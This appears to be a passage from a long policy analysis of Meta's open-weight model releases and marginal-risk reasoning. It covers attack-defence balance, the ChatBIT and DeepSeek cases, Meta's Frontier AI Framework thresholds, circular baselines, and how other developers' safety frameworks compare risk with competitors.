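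These gains are useful for companies that want to protect their customers. They do little to stop criminals, who can run a model without the filter. They are also weak evidence for publishing the model itself, because a company can release a filter while keeping the model closed.

### When attackers and defenders use the same model

One argument for open weights is that a model that finds security flaws helps the people who maintain software as much as those who attack it. In this account, maintainers use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code, and users install the update before an attacker exploits the same flaws.

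Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told Time in July 2024 that attackers need to get lucky once and defenders every time. Suppose, for example, that a program has 20 flaws. Its maintainers search with a model that finds each flaw 90% of the time, and they fix what they find. An attacker then searches with the same model. If the two searches are independent, there is a 9% chance for each flaw that the maintainers will miss it and the attacker will find it. The attacker then has an 85% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw.

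The searches are probably not independent, though. A model that overlooks a flaw for the maintainers may overlook it for the attacker too. In the extreme case, where the model always misses the same flaws, equal tools favour whoever searches first, because maintainers who do so will have fixed everything the attacker could find.

The defence argument is weakest in assuming that defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them, because publishing weights gives both groups the model on the same day. Maintainers still have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

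Open weights can keep classified work private, as Meta noted, and can also help defenders whose requests a closed model refuses because they look like attacks. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg said the hosting company Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. This incident shows that defenders find such models useful, but the argument depends on comparing that benefit with how much attackers gained from the same models, which one incident doesn't show.

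### Whether larger institutions can check smaller attackers

In his July 2024 essay, which Time quoted, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less. They can run more copies of a model for longer. In the invented example, maintainers with enough computing power to run a search that finds 99% of the flaws would cut the attacker's chance of finding one from 85% to about 17%.

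This protects people only if the institution spends its computing power on the right targets, can act on what it learns, and wants to protect those at risk. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, disputed the last of these. He told Time that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to strengthen their own power. He added that cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. An American agency may have more computing power than a criminal gang, but a small hospital often won't.

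The argument also does not explain why anyone should publish weights. Large institutions can buy access to closed models or train their own. Publication helps the gang and the small hospital, and it narrows the gap between the gang and the government, though the argument relies on a wide gap for protection. Zuckerberg could reply that the gang would otherwise use another open model, but that is the marginal-risk argument again and needs its own evidence. His other worry, about one company or government having far stronger AI than everyone else, weakens the case for relying on large actors as protectors.

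By August 2026 Zuckerberg no longer relied only on the argument that defenders would have models as good as attackers'. Meta said in an essay that month that defenders would get far more intelligence out of the same models, and would in some cases have more advanced ones. Defenders can have more advanced models only while somebody keeps those models closed. Meta did this that autumn, when it published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

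### Software and biology

The balance between attack and defence varies by field, mainly because defenders can respond faster in some fields than in others. A software company can write a fix in hours and send it to millions of machines overnight. Some machines will miss it, as happened before the WannaCry attack, but patching is quick and cheap, and more computing power speeds up much of the work.

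Vaccines are different. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first large regulators approved vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people had caught the virus by then. An AI model might shorten the design stage to days, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and factories would still have to produce the doses and nurses give them. Miotti told Time that a virus can spread and kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

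Even if giving attackers and defenders the same tools makes software safer, the same argument may fail for biological weapons, because a defender with ten thousand times an attacker's computing power can't make cells grow ten thousand times faster.

Meta responded to this in its August 2026 essay. Zuckerberg wanted regulators to approve treatments faster and governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge. These measures help regardless of which model an attacker uses. He also pointed out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a large scale, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking.

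He added that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That would be reasonable for a closed model, whose developer can tighten access after a warning. Once weights are published, an adjustment can affect only later releases, and in biology the first harmful example could be a catastrophe. Past restraint is some comfort, but would-be attackers had less help then.

### Earlier access for defenders

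Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its April 2026 rules for managing catastrophic risks, dealt with this balance more carefully than the company's essays. It acknowledged that a model which is good at finding vulnerabilities could help attackers exploit critical systems as well as help defenders repair them. If a model reached Meta's threshold for abilities that serve both purposes, Meta would do three things:

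- It would study how much the ability helped defenders and attackers, taking account of their actual motivation, money and skill.
- It would consider ways of releasing the model that gave defenders "differential access". Its examples were large software providers, widely used open-source projects and security services.
- It would test the model again with the protections available for the planned release, such as filters, limits on use, checks on users' identity and monitoring for abuse.

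Meta had said since 2024 that openness favours defenders, and it now undertook to study whether this was true for each such model. The argument from equal tools had lacked such a study. Meta did not specify in the passage how large an advantage for attackers would rule out an open release, and it promised only to "consider" giving defenders special access. It also named two benchmarks it had helped to create, AutoPatchBench for AI-written security fixes and CyberSOCEval for the work of security teams. These test how well models do defensive tasks, but the comparison also requires measuring how much the models help attackers.

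Differential access is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is safer when everyone has similar models, because its purpose is to make access unequal. Limits on use, identity checks and monitoring also work only while the model runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls, so publishing weights removes several of the measures that Meta was counting as protections.

The two policies are compatible if defenders get the model first and the public gets it later. The maintainers in the invented example would then have time to search before the attacker starts. Meta made a similar proposal in August 2026, when Zuckerberg suggested that leading laboratories share partly trained models with governments so that engineers could secure critical systems before release. The value of this head start depends on its length, but he also wanted to avoid any meaningful delay for the public.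 A few weeks might be enough to fix a popular web browser, but hardly enough to fix a power station's control systems.

Meta moved further from equal access in biology. It saw benefits in giving trusted researchers controlled access to a model's chemical and biological abilities, with fewer safeguards. It did not suggest that everyone else should have the same abilities so that people could check one another.

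### Whether the benefits lower marginal risk

A calculation of marginal risk should count any defensive benefit that prevents the same kind of harm, which is why Kapoor and colleagues' steps for assessing it include the ease of defence.

The defensive benefit of open weights also has to be measured against the alternatives to releasing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 successful cyberattacks a year. A company publishes a new model's weights, attackers use them to carry out 30 more, and defenders use them to prevent 20, so the total rises to 110. If the company had instead offered the model through an API and given security teams special access, attackers might have carried out 5 more and defenders prevented 15, for a total of 90. The open release therefore leads to 10 more attacks than no new model and 20 more than the API. The weights do help defenders, but the API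 would have given them most of the same benefit.

Other benefits of open weights, such as progress in watermarking, cheaper software for small companies and better medical research, do not reduce the risk in question, though a government or company may weigh them against it. Similarly, if open models prevented 1,000 ransomware attacks, this would not make a pandemic any less likely. Someone might still judge the benefits worth the risk, but that judgement would depend on values as well as evidence.

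Scrutiny can make a released model safer, but sometimes it helps only later models. If researchers find a flaw in one Llama model and Meta avoids it in the next, the next model is safer, and perhaps other companies' models are too, but the first remains as dangerous as before. That benefit can count in favour of a policy of open releases, but it is no reason to call the first release low-risk.

In April 2026, Meta set out its assessment of catastrophic risk before discussing benefits in a separate section, where it conceded that measuring benefits is difficult and involves subjective judgement. It had not separated the two in 2024, when it told NTIA that open models were generally safer. To support that claim, Meta would have had to show that openness prevents more harm than it causes, and more than supervised access would prevent.

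## Late 2024 and 2025: Chinese open models and Meta's written release rules

### An old Llama model and the Chinese army

Until late 2024 Meta and its critics argued mostly about criminals and terrorists. Then Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on a Llama model. Six researchers, some from institutes of the army's Academy of Military Science, had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on military conversations so that it could process intelligence and support operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

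ChatBIT's usefulness is hard to judge. The researchers wrote that it did better than some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the tool. They had only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau of Meta called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) that most models learn from. Her comparison understates what the researchers gained, since fine-tuning needs only a small set of examples.

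Reuters called the model Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first LLaMA, so it is unclear whether the researchers used weights that Meta had offered to the public or weights that had leaked.

Meta first replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules, which banned military uses. Pomfret and Pang pointed out that Meta had few ways to enforce those rules once the weights were public. Meta then argued, in a statement quoted in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model was "irrelevant" because China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology and Chinese companies were publishing open models at least as fast as American companies.

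This reply measures marginal risk against what a rival can do without Meta. That baseline is sensible for a state, which can train its own models, but the $1 trillion is weak evidence about ChatBIT. The figure covers a national technology effort and does not show what these six researchers would have used without Llama. The Chinese open models are better evidence, since the researchers could have downloaded one. These models are also the only part of the reply that applies to a fraudster, who lacks a state's budget. The researchers did choose Llama, which suggests it suited them better in some way, though the advantage may have been slight.

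Meta's reply also covered only an "outdated" model. By November 2024 the Chinese army could download Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had presented as a rival to the best closed models. To call that model irrelevant too, Meta would have had to compare it with the best Chinese models on military tasks. Its security researchers had compared it with the Chinese model Qwen 2 that summer, and Qwen 2 did better, but they were testing phishing rather than military tasks.

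A few days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that one contractor, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer thought Meta had probably started preparing the announcement before the story, given the number of partners, but noted the awkward timing. If a fine-tuned Llama is useful to American planners, it is hard to argue that one could never matter to Chinese planners. Meta's best answer is that the Americans had newer versions, but that answer again depends on the age of the model.

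Clegg also argued that a global standard for open models was likely to emerge "whether the United States engages or not", and that it should be American. The first point is the familiar forecast that others will publish comparable weights anyway. An American standard is a claimed benefit that would not change the risk of misuse.

Some politicians wanted to change the baseline by keeping American AI out of China's hands. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, said the case showed the need for export controls. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he did not see how anyone could keep China out of "the cookie jar", because its best scientists worked so closely with American ones. If Hannas was right, closing Llama would have denied the Chinese army little beyond one convenient model.

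### DeepSeek as a baseline

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released an advanced open-weight model and said its technology needed a fraction of the money and computing power its American rivals used. The Japan Times (2025) called this a test of Zuckerberg's strategy. He had presented Llama as the American foundation that developers around the world would build on, and those developers now had a strong Chinese alternative.

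Zuckerberg drew the opposite conclusion, telling investors on 29 January that there would be a global open-source standard, that it should be American for the country's own advantage, and that the news had "only strengthened our conviction" (Fortune, 2025).

He had a point about marginal risk. Meta had told the US government in 2024 that comparable weights would become available whatever it did, but had not estimated when. Now a capable Chinese open model was available, and no American company could withdraw it. DeepSeek's costs also mattered, because Withers had expected the cost of training to hold open models back. If a start-up could build one cheaply, others probably could too.

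The same comparison also reduces the benefits of releasing Llama, however. A hospital or small company that could not afford a closed model could now download DeepSeek's, so the next Llama would add less for honest users as well as criminals. NTIA had recommended applying the comparison to both risks and benefits. The main remaining benefit was that Llama's supplier was American, which is an argument about national influence.

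As a baseline, DeepSeek's model could help to justify publishing a Llama model that was no better at dangerous tasks, but a stronger one would need a new comparison.

### The Frontier AI Framework

Five days after Zuckerberg spoke to investors, Meta published written rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. It had promised them at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The rules partly met Patel's request to Zuckerberg that April to say in advance which findings would rule out a release. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta also said that open sourcing AI "is not optional" and was essential to America's lead.

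In the Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, Meta (2025) started from the disasters it wanted to prevent. It listed three kinds of cyber disaster:

- an automated break-in to a company network that follows the best security practices;
- automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them;
- widespread economic damage from automated long-running scams.

The other three concerned known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with little or moderate skill, known high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts, and new biological weapons.

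An outcome had to meet four conditions to be on the list. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. It had to be catastrophic, and its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and resources.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the path to that outcome. In one, small groups with little or moderate skill can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta listed interpreting scientific data, such as images, among the abilities that would help them. This is close to the laboratory tutor that Patel had described to Zuckerberg.

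Meta would then test whether a model had the abilities a scenario required. If it did, further tests, which might include an uplift study, would place it in one of three categories:

- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk sufficiently. The measure is "stop development", with access for only a small number of experts.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. The measure is "do not release" until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
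- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift. The measure is "release".

Meta's written rules apply the marginal-risk argument by categorizing each model according to how much risk it adds. Meta can release a model that adds little, even if the existing danger is great. The rules were also a concession, because they named a finding that would clearly keep a model's weights private, which Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay had not done.

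Meta did not specify how large an uplift counts as "significant." It wrote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive numerical measures, so experts would deliberate and senior leaders would approve the result. That is a fair description of the science, but without a defined threshold, outsiders cannot check a decision against the rule.

Meta's framework says to "stop development" of a model in the critical category, but the model can still be reclassified. Meta would pause and investigate whether other barriers still stood between the scenario and the disaster. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again, and the model could then move down to high. This is reasonable while the model is unreleased, because a disaster requires every step. But a barrier that exists today, such as a shortage of skilled laboratory workers,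 may disappear, and published weights will still be in circulation when it does.

Meta committed to testing models with the planned form of release in mind, including the tools that attackers could currently add. But several of the safeguards it listed, such as misuse filters and blocks on particular countries, work only on servers that Meta controls, and trained refusals are easy to remove. A model rated high risk would need other protections for an open release.

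### The baselines in the text

Meta wrote several different comparisons into the framework:

| Part of version 1.1 | What Meta compares with | Whether existing AI models belong to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "Net new" test for outcomes | Existing tools and resources | Not stated |
| Cyber scenarios | The price of criminal services on the black market or, for software flaws, a month or more of work by human experts | Not stated |
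| "Uniquely enabling", for critical risk | The world without this particular model | Yes, by implication |
| Uplift studies, which help separate high from moderate | A control group with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Yes |
| Definition of frontier AI | The most advanced models | Yes |

In Meta's 2024 uplift studies, control groups had only the internet, but under the framework the control group could also use other AI models.

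The change could determine a model's category. In an invented example, people succeed at a dangerous task 2% of the time with a search engine, 20% with existing models and 24% with Meta's new one. A committee that would have rejected a 22-point uplift over the search engine might accept a 4-point uplift over existing models.

The newer baseline is more realistic, but Meta did not specify which existing models the control group should have. A closed model that refuses most dangerous requests gives the group little help, so an open model would show a large uplift. If the researchers switch off the closed model's filters for the trial, the uplift looks smaller, although an ordinary criminal could not switch them off. The baseline also rises with each new release, including Meta's own, which critics considered circular.

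The "net new" test is harder to interpret. Version 1.1 refers to "existing tools and resources" without mentioning AI. A reader could count a rival's chatbot as an existing tool, so an outcome would drop off the list as soon as any company's model made it possible. Meta ruled out that reading in the April 2026 version by adding "but without access to general-purpose AI", but it still gave the control group of an uplift study access to existing AI models.

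In version 2, Meta lists disasters by imagining a world without general-purpose AI, and can judge each model by what it adds to a world that already has it. The two steps are compatible, since the first identifies the dangers that come from AI and the second assigns a share of them to one model. But a danger can be on the list even though no single model is ever responsible for it. If five companies release equally capable models on the same day, people may be able to do far more harm than the day before, and each company can correctly report that its own model made almost no difference.

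The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, raised a similar problem about the word "uniquely", asking whether a model still counts if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Meta's glossary at least partly answers this, since it defines the critical threshold by whether a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If an attacker could use another company's model just as well, the scenario would occur anyway, so Meta's model would not be critical. Human experts matter less because some scenarios specify attackers with little skill, who may have no expert to help them.

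A model that can carry an attacker through a scenario, but is not the only one that can, seems not to fit the high category either, because Meta reserved it for models that give significant uplift but do "not enable execution" of a scenario. That leaves moderate. If the control group already has a rival model with the same ability, the new one may show no significant uplift, and the measure for that result is "release". Meta may not have intended this, and its leaders could decide otherwise in a particular case. But under the rules as written, a company could release a very dangerous model because an equally dangerous one was already available.

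Meta wrote that if its model does not uniquely enable a scenario, "this essential part is still a barrier", so nobody can use the model to bring about the disaster. That conclusion holds if Meta's model cannot supply the essential part at all, but not if both Meta's model and a rival's can, because the barrier is then already gone.

The Center for AI Policy also criticised Meta's early tests for checking whether a model had "all" of the abilities that enable a scenario. A model that lacked one of them might never reach an uplift study, even if an attacker could fill the gap with a textbook, an accomplice or a second model. Meta planned to repeat the tests during training, which would detect abilities that emerged late but would not account for those the attacker supplied.

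### Models that only match their rivals

These tests applied only to models that counted as frontier AI, which version 1.1 defined in two ways. In the section on scope, Meta included models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it included only those that "exceed" them. When Meta revised the definition in 2026, its change log used the word "exceed" to describe the old one, which suggests that the narrower version was the official one.

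Under that definition, Meta could have published a model as capable as the best closed model in the world without applying the framework. The release would still have been a major change, because it would have given the public that level of ability for the first time without a developer who could monitor its use. The definition does not distinguish between open and closed models, and that difference is the subject of the dispute.

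It would also have excluded most of Meta's open releases, since stronger closed models existed at the time of each one from Llama 2 onwards. Llama 3.1 405B had beaten GPT-4 Turbo at one hacking task, but Meta did not explain whether exceeding a leading model in a single ability was enough.

Thorough tests are expensive, and a company far behind the frontier can often learn what to expect from studies of stronger models, so there is a case for a narrow definition. Meta also had a wider risk process for models outside the framework. But the case is weak for a model as capable as its leading competitors, particularly when researchers have studied the leading models with their filters and account monitoring in place.

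### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after the framework. After testing the models and comparable ones on automating attacks and exploiting flaws, the company concluded in the model card that they did not introduce risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. For chemical and biological weapons, it described expert-designed tests of whether the models could meaningfully help attackers, but gave no conclusion.

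Meta published no scores from either set of tests in the card. Its conclusion about cyber risk may well be right, since Llama 4 was well behind the leading models, but a reader could not tell whether Meta based it on Llama 4's weakness or on its similarity to the models tested beside it. The difference matters because a model similar to its rivals may still be able to do a great deal.

According to the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Meta disclosed how much data it used to train Llama 4 but not how it processed that data, and it named no outsider with access to the data. Outsiders therefore could not verify how far Meta had left dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Zuckerberg had suggested doing.

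### The letter of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about building a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted to share superintelligence's benefits as broadly as possible.

An analyst from JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg the same day whether his view of open source had changed, given the returns Meta needed on its investments. He answered that it had not "particularly changed", according to Meta's (2025) transcript. He said Meta had always kept some models to itself and would go on publishing leading ones. He gave two reasons for holding models back. Some were becoming so large that few other people could use them, so sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and real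 superintelligence would raise different safety concerns.

The safety explanation fits what Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 and Patel in 2024, that Meta might keep much more capable models closed. Nolan (2025) observed in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* that he had left himself room to do this. But he did not name a concern, a test result or a model. A concern about AI escaping human control could not have come from the framework in force at the time, which covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added loss of control in the 2026 version.

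More evidence supports the business explanation. Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, about $30 billion more than in 2024. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared the new remarks with Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, in which he wrote that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". He had also said that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not depend on selling access to its models. Now he was worried about competitors. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) read the letter as a change of course, in which Meta would keep for itself an assistant built on what only Meta knew about its users. The model would then be part of the product, so Meta would lose more by giving it away.

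Zuckerberg's remark about size belongs with the business reasons. A model too large for most people to run is also too large for most criminals, so its size lowers the marginal risk of publishing it. Those with data centres could still use it, including Meta's rivals and foreign governments.

The letter is also hard to reconcile with what Meta had argued since November 2024. Jiang's *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead* contrasted Meta's new caution with China's embrace of open models. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, then by Meta's own reasoning keeping Llama closed protects almost nobody. Withholding a model for safety would matter mainly if it were better than the best open ones, and those are also the models a company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep closed.

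Both explanations therefore predict that Meta would publish its weaker models and withhold its best. Disclosing how Meta had rated each withheld model under its own rules would help distinguish them. A rating of high or critical would support the safety explanation, while a moderate rating would suggest that Meta had withheld the model for other reasons. Zuckerberg did not promise in his letter to publish these ratings.

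## Where critics found the argument circular

An argument is circular if one of its premises assumes the conclusion. Critics of marginal-risk reasoning mostly wrote instead about boiling frogs, slippery slopes and races to the bottom, which are slightly different complaints. In their account, a company uses the reasoning to justify publishing a model, and publishing it makes true the premise the company will use to justify the next one. This loop is causal rather than logical, but "circular" is a fair description if the company's only support for the premise is releases that the same reasoning justified. Some of the criticisms meet that standard, while others show only that a premise was weak or convenient.

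### Small steps on a rising baseline

Chen and Alaga, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), reviewed AI developers' safety policies and distinguished two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which one they meant, and warned that with post-AI baselines every model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

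The critics' charge of circularity has three premises: a release is acceptable if it adds little to what people can already do, a published model becomes part of what people can already do, and nobody limits the total risk. It follows that a long enough series of acceptable releases can reach any level of risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempting a harmful task succeed 2% of the time with search alone, and that each new open model adds 0.8 percentage points. A release passes if it adds no more than 1 point.

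| Release | Success rate | Increase over the latest model | Increase over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.8 (passes) | 0.8 (passes) |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8 (passes) | 1.6 (fails) |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.8 (passes) | 2.4 (fails) |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.8 (passes) | 3.2 (fails) |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.8 (passes) | 4.0 (fails) |

Measured against the latest model, all five releases pass and the success rate triples. Measured against search, the second release already fails.

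A company that skipped the first four models and published the fifth would add 4 points at once and fail by a wide margin. The newsletter post *marginal risk is bs* made the general objection that a developer can shrink its marginal risk by splitting the same progress into smaller releases. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but the writer had not seen anyone propose one. The writer also argued that ten developers who each add 1% in a month add 10% in total. That holds only if each company's model goes beyond the last one, because ten equally capable models published on the same day raise the success rate no more than one of them would.

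The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commission from a large group of experts, warned that a company or regulator must first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk, or else it would end up like the proverbial frog that fails to notice the water heating up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the warning, described marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models, and added that acceptable increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial total. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against fixed criteria, while AI developers use several baselines and let them shift.

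Current proposals still have this weakness. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a model that only replicates cheap and accessible abilities as adding minimal risk, and it bases the amount of checking on the model's distance from the best closed models. Models well below that frontier need only simplified tests. But as the frontier rises, increasingly capable models count as well below it, so a model that needed the most intensive checks one year could get the lightest in a later one.

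Defenders reasonably reply that a single decision controls only one increment. By the fifth release, people succeed 5.2% of the time whatever the company does, so withholding the model prevents 0.8 points of harm, not 4. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues for marginal measures where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

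A fixed baseline would also rule out harmless releases. If a small company now published a sixth model, no better than the third, the model would exceed search by 2.4 points and fail, although nobody planning harm would choose it over the fifth. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, supports this side on the grounds that people increasingly understand the risks of models behind the frontier, while the risks of frontier models may be novel.

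The charge of circularity also does not apply to the six-step method that Meta cited to the US government in 2024. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists analysing the existing risk in the absence of open models as one of the steps. An assessor completing that step for each of the five releases would record the same 2% each time, and readers would see the gap widen. The fault lies with companies that use only the method's comparison and leave out the rest, as Meta largely did.

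Each of the five decisions is defensible, and no premise is circular, but it is a mistake to infer that the series is acceptable because every step was. Limits on both the increase and the total would prevent this mistake. If the total passed its limit, banning the harmless sixth model would be the wrong response. Chen and Alaga recommended that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable, and the 2025 experts pointed out that better defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve. If tighter checks on orders of dangerous materials halved every success rate in the example, the fifth model would bring the rate to 3%. But a company that considers only the increase from each model has no reason to wait for those checks.

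A relative baseline need not creep upwards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions the European transport regulators' principle that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. Even the first model in the example would fail this test, because it adds some risk.

### Meta's earlier models as an excuse for the next

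The rising baseline is more awkward when the company deciding on the next release also published the last one. The next release looks acceptable because it adds little risk beyond that of existing models, but those models include the company's own earlier weights, and releasing them was the same kind of decision it is now defending.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the sharpest version of this objection. The researchers accepted that comparing a new language model with other available models, instead of with the web, can be valuable. They objected to a developer using its own previous open release as the baseline for a new one, which they called "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had already noted that it was unclear whether a baseline should include a company's own systems or only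 its competitors'.

The US government had asked for evidence that weights similar to those of closed models would become widely available. In its March 2024 submission, Meta gave its own Llama 2 as the contemporary example, then named Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral as open models that would go on to match and exceed closed ones. Vicuna was a version of the first LLaMA, so two of the four examples came from Meta's own work. This made the argument partly circular, because Meta was citing its own releases as evidence that such weights become available.

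Four months later, Meta avoided this fault when it compared people using Llama 3.1 405B with people who had only the internet. Its 2025 framework made the fault possible again, because it let control groups use existing AI models and did not exclude older Llama models.

Predicting what one more release will do requires counting every model people can already get, including Meta's own. Meta's defenders can say that a criminal does not care who published a model, and they are right about a single release. But anyone judging Meta's release policy has to count the company's earlier releases against it.

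A simple fix is to leave a company's own models out of its baseline, though this affects only companies that lead the open field. In the example, suppose the company has published the model with a 5.2% success rate and now wants to publish the one with 6%. If the best rival open model has a rate of 3.6%, the increase over rivals is 2.4 points, and the release fails the test. If a rival has also reached 5.2%, the fix changes nothing. Meta led the open field with Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, but by October 2026 it no longer did. Lambert estimated that, without that week's releases by Meta and the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

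This charge does show circularity, but only where a company takes its earlier releases as given. If the company had justified each of those releases against something outside its control, the argument would not be circular. The first public release in Meta's sequence was Llama 2, and Meta had published no comparison between Llama 2 and the web when it released the model.

### A forecast that companies help to fulfil

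Meta also argued that weights like those of closed models "are/will be widely available in any event". If that is true, withholding one model achieves little. Critics replied that companies that act on this forecast by releasing weights help make it true.

Withers pointed out in 2024 that policy influences how soon someone publishes stronger weights. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* extends the point to a whole industry. If companies included the systems they expected from competitors in their baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

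In a hypothetical case, three companies have equally capable models. Each would keep its weights private if it expected the other two to do so, because its restraint would then protect people, but would publish if it expected another to publish, because restraint would then achieve nothing. Whether all three expect publication or all three expect restraint, their forecast comes true because they act on it. A correct forecast of publication therefore doesn't prove that publication was inevitable. This is a coordination problem, and an agreement or a law could change the outcome in a way that no company could alone.

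In 2024 Meta had a large part in the outcome it was predicting. Withers singled it out among the well-resourced laboratories that had shown a strong commitment to releasing ever more powerful models. He also reported that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to train models of similar performance, which means that some of the foreign competition Meta described as unavoidable had drawn on Meta's own work.

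The best evidence for Meta's side came later. Meta published no successor to Llama 4 between April 2025 and August 2026, but open models kept improving. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies released stronger ones, and OpenAI published open weights too. So the forecast held while Meta was largely absent. This shows that by 2026 no single American company could have kept such weights off the internet. It does not show what would have happened if Meta had never published Llama, since the Chinese laboratories had its methods by then.

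Whether the argument is circular depends on who makes it and when. In 2024 Meta was the leading publisher of open weights, and its forecast rested partly on its own intentions. By 2026 the same forecast was closer to an ordinary observation about other developers. A government considering a rule for all American developers can use the forecast only for foreign ones, because the rule would determine what the American companies do.

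### Open and closed developers citing each other

Meta defended open release partly on the ground that the safeguards on closed models fail, so an open release adds little risk. The makers of closed models wrote rules that let them relax their safeguards if someone else releases a similar model without safeguards, because strict ones would then achieve little. Together, the two positions are circular, since each side cites the other's lack of effective safeguards to justify its own choice.

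Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, collected the closed companies' rules in October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by then, and at least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication:

- **Anthropic** in 2023 allowed for looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting the government. From October 2024 it said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
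- **OpenAI** added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. It had to confirm the rival's release rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.
- **Google DeepMind** said in September 2025 that it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security.
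- **Microsoft** considered what a model adds to existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models".
- **Amazon** compared its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other models.

Under Meta's rule, a model is critical only if it "uniquely" enables a threat scenario. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied this rule in practice. A separate review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave Google DeepMind a lower score on how it defines tolerable risk after the company allowed risk relative to competitors to justify deployment.

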